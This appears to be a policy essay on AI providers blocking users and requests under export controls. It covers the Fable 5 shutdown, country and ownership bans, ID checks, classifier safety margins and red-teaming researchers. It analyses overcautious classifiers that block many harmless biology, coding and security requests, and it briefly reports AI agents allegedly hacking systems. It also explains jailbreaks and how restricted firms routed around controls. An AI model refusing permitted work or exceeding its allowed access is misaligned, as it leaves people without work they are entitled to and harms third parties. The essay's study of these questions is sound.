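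But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and customers had just learned that its best product could vanish overnight. The company had also spent all day resisting the models' removal, which would be odd if it wanted them off. A company that cared only about obeying the order would have done the same on the first night, so the shutdown itself is no evidence of a political motive. Mythos 5 stayed closed to American partners for two weeks, which is slightly better evidence, but fear of penalties and the ban on foreign staff explain that well enough.

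Officials had first demanded that Anthropic take both models down altogether. After the letter went out, one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Export law gives Commerce no obvious power to stop an American company from serving Americans at home, so officials may have used an order about foreign persons because it was the closest option they had. If so, Anthropic went beyond what the letter required but not beyond what the officials wanted. Similarly, banks sometimes say that an examiner's questions lead them to drop customers whom the written rules allow them to keep.

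Cutting off American users was still over-compliance as defined here, because the law allowed Anthropic to serve them and it stopped in order to avoid a breach. But the case is weak evidence that vague wording causes over-compliance. The main cause was that Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals and had no time to find out. Unclear duties to check users probably prolonged the shutdown, though nobody knows by how many days.

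### What did the shutdown cost?

The models were offline for 18 days, but there are few other hard numbers. Anthropic referred to "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which describes how many could have used Fable 5 but not how many had come to rely on it in three days.

Most of the published evidence of harm is anecdotal. In Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, a researcher said that a day and a half with the model had advanced her work in ways that would otherwise have taken much longer. Security experts signed a letter arguing that the ban kept American professionals from using the models for defence. These complaints are believable, but they come from people who wanted the models back, and they do not measure how much work the shutdown delayed.

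Anthropic's defence makes the loss to security teams look smaller. If Claude Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report, defenders could use one of them for that kind of work instead. The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious, because Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days before the shutdown, too short a time for a useful comparison of how many flaws its users repaired each week before and during it.

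Legion LegalTech, which had built Fable 5 into its software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that each day without the model disrupted its product and left its engineers idle.

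Legion's complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, states that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". Legion had a legal reason to say this. A company that sues the government generally has to show that the government caused its loss, and Legion's case would be weaker if Anthropic had chosen to cut off more people than it had to. The claim is convincing for Legion's developers in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had sorted its users perfectly. It is less convincing for any staff who were American citizens working in the United States.

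The case was still pending when Mayer Brown described it on June 30. Commerce lifted the controls that day, which left the judge with no order to vacate. Courts sometimes continue with a case like this when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the option to do so. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model if they did not follow the voluntary review process.

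## What else do AI providers block, and how much of it does the law require?

Unlike the June shutdown, which affected everyone for 18 days, other blocks last for years and affect only some people, such as everyone in a particular country or anyone who asks about viruses. The law requires some of these blocks, but others go well beyond it, and the companies seldom explain exactly why.

### Country lists

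AI providers publish lists of the countries they serve. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omitted 21 of the United Nations' 193 members, Google's list for its Gemini API omitted nine, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omitted eight.

| Countries | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | US sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Left out | Left out | Left out | Broad embargoes |
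| Syria | Left out | Left out | Left out | Broad sanctions until June 2025 |
| Belarus, China, Russia | Left out | Left out | Left out | Many listed companies and officials, and some kinds of trade |
| Venezuela | Left out | Served | Left out | Mainly the government and state companies |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Left out | Left out | Served | Mainly listed people and groups |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Left out | Served | Served | Mainly listed people and groups |

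American providers have little choice about the first row, although the Treasury has allowed some personal communication software in Iran since 2010 and widened that permission in 2022. In 2024 Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, listed only Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine as places that sanctions and export law prevented it from serving. The list suggests that there was no general ban on serving ordinary people in China or Russia, though it reflects one company's reading of the law, and a video game raises fewer security questions than an AI model.

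About 400 million people live in the 11 countries that only Anthropic leaves out. OpenAI and Google are subject to the same US sanctions, so the law evidently does not require providers to refuse everyone there. Anthropic itself serves Iraq and Lebanon, where the United States also sanctions listed people. Perhaps customers in most of the 11 countries would bring in too little money to pay for the checks, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 customers.

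A country may also be missing from a provider's list for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Anthropic left out Canada when it opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, as did Google with Bard, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*. Google's current list omits French Polynesia but includes Heard Island, which has no permanent inhabitants. In China, a provider would also need to satisfy local regulators before offering a chatbot to the public.

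Companies can keep blocking a country after the sanctions behind the block have ended. The United States lifted its broad sanctions on Syria on June 30, 2025, and in September it stopped requiring export licences for software and technology with mainly civilian uses, according to OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026). All three AI companies still excluded Syria in the first half of 2026. In *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked why the block remained, and another suggested that it might also depend on compliance and operational requirements.

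Google's Gemini became available in Syria on September 9, 2026, as Deeb reported in *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (2026). This was more than 14 months after the broad sanctions ended, but only 16 days after the State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That month, Syrians also began to regain access to Microsoft's app store, though not reliably, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits*.

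The timing suggests that both companies had been waiting for the terrorism listing to end. Google had some reason to wait, because export restrictions remained on products with military uses and it may have been unsure how officials would classify a powerful AI model. But in July, Syria's communications minister had predicted that people would soon stop needing virtual private networks to reach foreign services, so Google may have been preparing for months.

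Country blocks don't keep everyone out. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI did not allow it. This is probably because English is not the main language in those countries, so their scientists had more to gain from help with writing papers.

### What Slack and GitHub reversed

Software companies made similar decisions before AI providers did. In December 2018 the workplace-messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it had linked to sanctioned countries. Some of them lived in Canada or the United States and had only visited Iran. Slack said it had relied on internet addresses and had no information about users' nationality.

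Within days Slack apologised, restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, and announced a narrower policy. It would block people while they were in a sanctioned country but would no longer close their accounts for having been there. Sanctions law had not changed in the meantime, so the original closures went further than the law required.

In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns customers that they may be unable to log in while travelling in a country it does not serve. Some still get an error message after returning home, and OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cookies.

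GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. They lost access to private projects and paid services but could still use public projects. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said US trade law required the restrictions. In January 2021, after about two years of talks, GitHub received a US Treasury licence for Iran and restored full service there.

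The two reversals suggest different causes. Slack could correct its mistake on its own, but GitHub waited for the government's permission. The GitHub case therefore looks more like compliance with a strict law than over-compliance, although the company might have interpreted the law cautiously.

### Chinese and Russian owners

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its country restrictions to companies abroad. A company cannot use Claude, wherever it operates, if owners from China or another country Anthropic does not serve hold more than half of it. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* described this as an industry first.

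Suppose a family in Shanghai owns 60% of a toy shop in Singapore. The shop cannot use Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean and nobody in the family is on a sanctions list. If the family reduced its stake to 40%, the ownership rule would no longer apply.

US law did not require anything like this. The half-ownership test in sanctions law counts only owners on a sanctions list. Even the data-centre rule that Commerce issued 14 months later applies only to customers using a significant amount of computing power, and the toy shop would not use that much.

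Anthropic's main stated reason was national security. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), it argued that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* adds that distillation was another concern. Anthropic had also cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as reasons for not serving China itself, so fear of the law may have played some part.

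Anthropic expected the ownership rule to cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Avoiding the cost of customer checks was therefore probably not the main reason for the rule. Amodei had also publicly called for restrictions on China's access to technology. Anthropic would probably have kept the rule even if Commerce had promised never to penalise it for serving Chinese-owned companies, so the rule does not look like over-compliance in the narrow sense.

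In June 2026 Anthropic accused companies affiliated with Alibaba of a massive campaign to copy its models through distillation, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). By July it was trying harder to detect Chinese users after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, according to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026).

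Customers do not always know about the ownership rule. In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule was already a year old. Anthropic had announced a new usage policy for November 12, but its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes only clarified existing rules.

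### Who has to show a passport?

Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that connecting from a country Anthropic does not serve, or reselling access without permission, may trigger a check. A year earlier, OpenAI had begun requiring developers to show an ID from a supported country before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API.

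No general US law required these checks. The 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers would have come closest, but it never took effect. Both companies were mainly enforcing their own rules about who could use their models, although identifying customers also helps a provider avoid serving someone on a sanctions list.

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they submitted Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. US sanctions do not impose a blanket ban on serving Russian citizens in New Zealand, and Anthropic's published restrictions are based on location and ownership, not citizenship. If Anthropic closed the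 account solely because of the subscriber's Russian passport, it did more than the law or its own policy required.

Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the users who face checks are not a random group. Somebody who logged in from Moscow last winter is more likely to face a check, to have a Russian passport, and to lose the account because of that login. Some Chinese passport holders report keeping their accounts, while others report passing one check and losing access later, so a blanket ban on Chinese passports is unlikely.

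Anthropic could settle whether nationality led to account closures by comparing users who had the same login history but different passports. If it closed, say, 30% of the Russians' accounts and 5% of the New Zealanders', nationality would be a likely cause. By mid-November, it had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

### How the safety margin works

A classifier can block a question without closing the user's account. Anthropic explains how it sets its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 by dividing requests into roughly four groups:

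- clearly harmless requests, which the classifier allows;
- requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, which it blocks as a safety margin;
- ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, which could help a defender or an attacker;
- clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits.

The classifier is meant to block everything except the first group. Anthropic includes the safety margin because classifiers make mistakes, and a harmful request may look slightly safer than it is. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only get the user an answer to a request in the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

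To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A wide margin raises those figures to 99% and 4%.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 40,000 |

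The wider margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks about 35,000 more harmless ones, or almost 9,000 for each harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if one of the four would help someone shut down a hospital, but it isn't if all four would only produce malware that anyone can already download.

No US law specified how wide the margin should be, or even which cybersecurity questions a public model had to refuse. Anthropic said it set a large margin because of the risk of misuse, and it accepted the false positives so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

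Government pressure played a larger part in the classifier that Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned on July 1. Although Anthropic thought that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

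Anthropic had good reasons to fix a known weakness, but it probably would not have blocked work it considered routine so quickly without Commerce's export controls. Commerce could also reimpose them. Of all the classifier changes, this one looks most like over-compliance, even though Anthropic was responding to officials' demands rather than a published rule.

### What does "under 5%" leave out?

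At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could be much higher for the people most likely to trigger them. For example, if 40 of 1,000 sessions were about biology, and the classifiers blocked something in all 40 and in none of the others, the overall rate would be only 4%, but the biologists would hardly be able to use the model.

The figure also combines false positives with correct blocks, and it may count a session with ten blocked requests the same as a session with one. People who give up on a subject after a few refusals would lower the rate, even though the model would have become less useful to them. The figure dates from before Anthropic added the stricter classifier.

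The launch average was especially uninformative for biology because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, as it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It did not cite a legal requirement. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the classifier could not yet reliably distinguish such work from ordinary medicine. Without the broad block, Anthropic would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

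In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts for comments. It then trained the filter on new examples and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now help users with lab results or a biology course, but it still passes many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker model.

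The 85% figure does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. But the change is good evidence that a provider can narrow a filter within two months if it has a better way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic gave technical reasons for the change and did not cite a new legal permission, so the law probably wasn't the reason the filter had been so broad.

Fable 5.2, released in November, has much the same rules. Users should still "expect high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In a fallback, an older model answers instead, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic also restricts a narrow set of requests about AI development.

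The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A student who uploads a toxicology reading list just to have it alphabetized could therefore trigger a fallback. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, even when the block comes before any answer. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage are free, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

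Anthropic refuses requests to extract Fable's private reasoning, and this kind of block has no fallback. Another company could use that reasoning to train a competing model, so preventing copying is a likely motive.

### Telling the motives apart

Like the dentists in Arvania, customers who lose access to an AI model usually cannot tell why. The provider may fear the law or want to avoid a cost, but it may also be following its own safety policy or trying to prevent copying of its model.

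One way to find out is to see what makes a provider lift a block.

| Motive | What should end or shrink the block | Case that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of breaking the law | A clearer rule or a promise of no penalties | Gemini in Syria |
| The firm's safety policy | A better way to recognise dangerous requests | Fable 5's biology filter |
| Protection from copying | A way to make the model's answers less useful for training a competitor | Requests to extract Fable's reasoning |
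| Cost | Cheaper checks or more profitable customers | The 11 countries that only Anthropic leaves out |

The test works best when only one thing changes. In Syria, the end of sanctions also made the market more attractive, so either legal risk or profit, or both, could explain Google's decision. Comparing companies also helps. For example, OpenAI's presence in Ethiopia is good evidence that US law does not keep Anthropic out, though Anthropic's lawyers may still be more cautious than OpenAI's.

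The companies' own explanations are weaker evidence. A phrase like "legal, regulatory, and security risks" covers at least two motives, and customers may resent a block less if a company blames the law than if it admits that serving them is not worth the expense. Internal records from before the decision would be more informative, especially a legal memo or a calculation of what the checks would cost. A court could order a provider to disclose them, but few customers would sue over a $20 subscription.

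A provider's safety policy can also create legal risk. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found many of the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

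A company that has promised "appropriate" safeguards may widen a filter because its lawyers fear that California will interpret the word strictly. Its safety policy and its fear of the law would then not be separate reasons for the wider filter. More precise promises would reduce the uncertainty but make a breach easier to prove, so companies have some reason to keep their promises vague.

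## How well does the bank evidence predict what AI providers do?

The bank record suggests six things to expect of AI providers, although the evidence for some of them is weak even for banks. Companies that rent out computing power resemble banks more closely than companies that offer models do, so each group has its own marks below. Most of the marks depend on only one or two cases.

| Prediction from banking | Companies that offer models | Companies that rent out computing power |
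|---|---|---|
| Firms first drop customers who bring in little compared with the cost of checking them | Untested | Contradicted so far |
| One large, unexpected penalty changes the conduct of firms that did not pay it | Untested | Untested |
| Firms cut by what is cheap to see, such as country or owner, instead of by actual risk | Supported | Supported |
| Official reassurance without protection from liability changes little | Untested | Contradicted so far |
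| Refused customers move to less supervised suppliers | Partly supported | Supported |
| Customers return more slowly than they left | Contradicted in June, supported in Syria | Untested |

### Who gets refused first?

For banks, checking a small customer could easily cost more than that customer brought in. The same reason may explain why Anthropic's country list leaves out 11 countries, most of them poor, that OpenAI and Google serve. That explanation holds only if Anthropic would serve those countries once checks became cheaper, and it has not published what the checks would cost or what it would earn there.

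Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies shut out valuable customers, but it isn't a fair test either, because the main stated reason was national security, not the cost of checks.

Some of the biggest customers for computing power are losing access first. In late November 2026, sellers of Nvidia's AI chips reportedly told neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report with two unnamed sources. Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Banking probably differed because a correspondent bank ran some legal risk with any respondent, however small, whereas the November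 rule requires a licence only if a data centre supplies Chinese companies with a lot of computing power.

The prediction that providers will use simple checks in place of the full legal test holds up better. The chip sellers reportedly asked only whether a neocloud had Chinese customers, while the rule also depends on how much computing power those customers use and what for. Country lists are another example. This support is weaker than it looks, though, because the law itself often sorts customers by headquarters and owner, so a data centre that does the same is partly just following the law.

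The June shutdown fits the comparison with banks badly, because banks that de-risk drop some categories of customer, whereas Anthropic cut off everyone. It did so because a firm that fears a penalty needs an indirect test that errs towards refusing people, and IP addresses would have let in too many foreigners.

### Has one penalty changed other firms' behaviour?

No AI provider appears to have paid a fine yet for giving a customer access to a model or to AI computing power. In the closest recent case, which involved other technology, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over allegations that it improperly exported products to Huawei, a sanctioned Chinese company, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. That is less than half a percent of what BNP Paribas paid. Bosch also avoided prosecution by cooperating, so other firms might conclude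 that they should report their mistakes rather than leave the market.

California has sued OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents in the summer of 2026. The lawsuit concerns what the agents did, not which customers OpenAI served. Johnson, who covered the November rule in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), also reported the lawsuit.

The June order was large and unexpected, so it might have frightened Anthropic's competitors the way the BNP fine is thought to have frightened banks. If it had, they should have become more reluctant to serve foreigners. There is little sign of this, and Google opened Gemini to Syria three months later.

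Competitors may have thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Nance and colleagues similarly argued that HSBC's compliance had been so poor that careful banks had less to fear. A competitor that believed the official would have reason to cooperate faster with the White House, but not to drop its customers in Canada.

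Firms nevertheless have growing reason to react more strongly. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

The closest thing to a test for computing power came on November 24, when the US put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist over suspected chip diversion. CNBC reported the chip sellers' new condition two days later. But the November rule had taken effect only the week before, so the effect of the blacklisting can't be separated from that of the rule.

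### Do firms trust official reassurance?

US officials told banks that they did not have to drop whole categories of customers, but many banks still worried about what their examiners would think. Data-centre builders seem to have been more trusting when the Commerce Department promised in May 2025 not to enforce the Biden administration's rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

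Investors did not wait for the formal repeal 18 months later. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Many of those projects would make little sense without advanced chips, so investors presumably expected Commerce to keep its promise. This counts against the prediction, although the profits from AI may have been high enough to outweigh the legal risk. The promise was also more specific than most of what banks heard, since Commerce named a rule and said it would not enforce it.

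Some companies may have trusted the promise too much. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a licence requirement from November 2023 had stayed in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. The requirement covered advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the 2025 rollback had created. An exporter that had sold chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, thinking that the promise covered the sale, might have been breaking the law for a year. Companies may be more sceptical of the next promise as a result.

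Companies that offer models have not had a comparable promise, so the prediction remains untested for them.

### Where do refused customers go?

Critics of de-risking often warned that it would push people towards cash and unlicensed money dealers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that banks withdrew. Many of the exporters that Borchert and colleagues followed found no other way to get paid and exported less.

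Chinese technology companies have found substitutes more easily. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. When renting also became harder, black-market prices rose. In early November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

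These companies were mostly reacting to strict laws rather than to over-compliance, but a refused customer has the same reason to look elsewhere either way. The black market is also much harder for officials to monitor than a cloud provider, which at least knows how much each customer uses.

The evidence about AI models is less clear. Scientists in countries that OpenAI does not serve still use ChatGPT, and Chinese companies have reportedly accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Both groups use the provider that excluded them, but through less supervised routes. Other refused users may turn to open-weight models, which they can run without anyone checking their requests.

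### How quickly do customers come back?

Users lost Fable 5 within five hours of Commerce's letter and got it back after 18 days. Anthropic spent almost all of that time waiting for the government, and it restored the model the day after Commerce lifted the controls, far sooner than one would expect from the bank record.

Anthropic had little to rebuild because its customers' accounts still existed, and it badly wanted the business back. By contrast, a correspondent bank that has dropped a respondent may need to examine the respondent again and hire staff to monitor it, even though the relationship was barely profitable before.

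Google's 14-month delay in Syria was more like the banks' experience. Syria was a small market with some export restrictions still in place, so Google had less to gain from moving quickly. Slow returns may therefore mostly affect customers who bring in little money.

### How do AI providers differ from banks?

AI providers can block a single request, just as banks can reject a single payment, but a bank usually sees only the names, the amount and perhaps a short reference, while an AI provider's classifier can check the whole text of a request. AI providers should therefore close fewer accounts, but they may also refuse more requests unnecessarily, because customers seldom leave over one blocked question. Checking the text does not help when the law depends on who is asking, because a classifier can't distinguish a French engineer's question about a spreadsheet from an American's.

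Only a few companies make the most capable models, so one company's cautious decision can affect far more people than a single bank's would, and those people have fewer equally good alternatives. But officials can negotiate with each company directly, which is how the June shutdown ended after 18 days. They could hardly have agreed terms with every correspondent bank in that time. Having few providers makes very large cut-offs more likely but should also make them shorter.

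Another difference is that a new user usually costs an AI provider little to serve, so the provider has reason to keep customers who pay very little, as long as it doesn't have to check each one. Suppose a subscriber brings in $4 of profit a month. A $30 identity check would take more than seven months to pay for itself, and many subscribers will have cancelled by then. Low costs therefore protect small customers much less under a rule that requires individual checks. They also give less protection when computing power is scarce, because the provider can then replace a refused customer with another.

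Customers refused by an AI provider can often use an open-weight model instead, although it may be less capable. Customers refused by a correspondent bank have no equivalent option. Open-weight models reduce the harm of refusing a lawful customer, but they also reduce the security benefit of refusing a dangerous one, who can continue where the provider can't monitor them. They give providers a commercial reason to refuse fewer customers, because a company that has set up an open-weight model may not come back.

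Providers' own safety aims lead them to refuse more requests, and clearer laws would not remove those aims. Fable 5's first biology filter blocked questions it should have allowed, and counting all of them as over-compliance would greatly exaggerate the effect of unclear rules.

Finally, one misused model might do far more harm than one bad payment. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, closing them benefited society only if the one prohibited customer who got through would do more than about $4.2 million of harm. If that customer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million, and closing the accounts would be justified. The size of the possible harm also makes governments more likely to act suddenly and threaten severe penalties, which gives providers more reason to be cautious. A provider responding to the penalty rather than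 the danger may then refuse customers who could do no serious harm.

The bank evidence should be most useful for rules about who a customer is, such as nationality or ownership rules, because being able to read requests helps a provider very little in applying them. If a rule is about what people do with a model, providers are more likely to refuse too many questions than to close too many accounts.

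### Computing power after the November rule

A company that rents out chips knows less about its customers' work than a company that offers a model, because customers who rent chips run their own software. Chip rental also involves a chain of firms, as correspondent banking does. A chip seller supplies a neocloud, which rents the chips to customers the seller has never met.

Nvidia began to restrict this business before the government did. By early November 2026, it was requiring neoclouds to provide at least 51% of their services to companies without ties to China. Its sales staff conveyed this requirement orally, with no official document, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. BIS announced its rule on November 16, so the rule cannot have prompted Nvidia's requirement, though Nvidia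 may have expected a similar rule. An unwritten requirement is hard for a neocloud to interpret or challenge, as examiners' hints were for banks.

The sellers' later condition was much stricter. Suppose a data centre in Norway has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and wants to buy more:

| What it rents to Chinese companies | Does the rule require a licence? | Nvidia's 51% condition | The sellers' reported condition |
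|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chips for training a chatbot | No, below the threshold | Met | Not met |
| 1,000 chips for an online shop's recommendations | No, exempt | Met | Not met |
| 1,000 chips for training a chatbot | Yes | Met | Not met |
| 6,000 chips for an online shop's recommendations | No, exempt | Not met | Not met |

In three of these cases, the data centre could lose its supply of chips over business that needs no licence under the rule. If the report is accurate and the sellers are acting out of fear of the rule, this is over-compliance, and it is happening under a rule with an exact numerical threshold.

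The threshold does not help a seller much because the seller cannot see how many chips the neocloud rents to Chinese companies across all linked data centres, or whether the online shop is really using its 1,000 chips for recommendations. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has bought the chips. An official may later ask what the seller should have noticed at the time of the sale. A ban on all Chinese customers is easier to write into a contract and leaves a wide margin for mistakes.

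The refusals may block a fairly small amount of lawful business. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. If so, many of the refused customers would have needed a licensed data centre anyway. The report also does not identify or count the sellers that set the condition.

Sellers may have other reasons too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates any chips. Such lists help a company follow export law, but they also help it decide who should get scarce chips. When demand exceeds supply, a seller loses almost nothing by refusing a neocloud with Chinese customers.

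A neocloud that gives up those customers may not lose much either. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), which cites an index by the start-up Liquid Compute. For 1,000 chips in constant use, that drop would reduce annual rental income of $68 million by about $4.6 million. A neocloud might well accept that loss to protect its supply of new chips, provided it can find other customers. The price had already begun to fall in October, so the rule probably accounts for only part of the drop. Even after the drop, the price was far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

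Lenders are also becoming more careful. Banks are asking clients who uses their chips and want proof that they follow US rules, according to The Business Times. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

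Malaysia's government responded more narrowly to the blacklisting of Megaspeed. It had its investment agency tell data centres not to serve the seven listed firms, and did not ask them to drop Chinese customers in general. This instruction was much easier to follow than a demand for "robust due diligence", because an operator could start by comparing its customers' names with the list.

If sellers still refuse to supply data centres that get a licence by the February deadline, fear of the rule will be a less convincing explanation. Some of the capacity may be gone by then. Thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and Asian operators are now looking for American customers. If the American customers sign multi-year contracts, a licence in February will come too late to bring the Chinese customers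 back.

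## What happens to safety and security research?

Safety and security researchers often have to ask a model for what its provider wants to block. To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a safety researcher might ask it for instructions in 500 different ways. A security researcher might ask for a working attack on a hospital's booking system because the hospital has hired her to test it. These requests are hard for a classifier to distinguish from malicious ones, because a poisoner or a thief would use much the same words.

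The provider therefore needs to know who is asking, but many researchers find it hard to prove who they are. A bank can vouch for its security team, but nobody can vouch for a student in Nairobi who earns rewards by reporting software flaws, or for a retired engineer who tests chatbots in his spare time.

### Company terms and the proposed safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who broke the terms could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Companies had already suspended some researchers without giving them a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal.

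Researchers also held back from work that the companies might have tolerated. Some tested text instead of more provocative images, shared their results only with close contacts, or waited to see what others got away with. Like a firm under an unclear rule, a researcher had reason to avoid anything that might be prohibited, because a violation could mean losing a tool she needed for all her other work. Longpre and coauthors based this account on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, so it is good evidence that researchers held back, but it doesn't show how often they did.

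They asked companies to make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. The US Justice Department had adopted a similar policy in 2022, saying prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The second promise, a technical one, was not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To stop impostors from exploiting this, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualified. Or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to get their accounts back.

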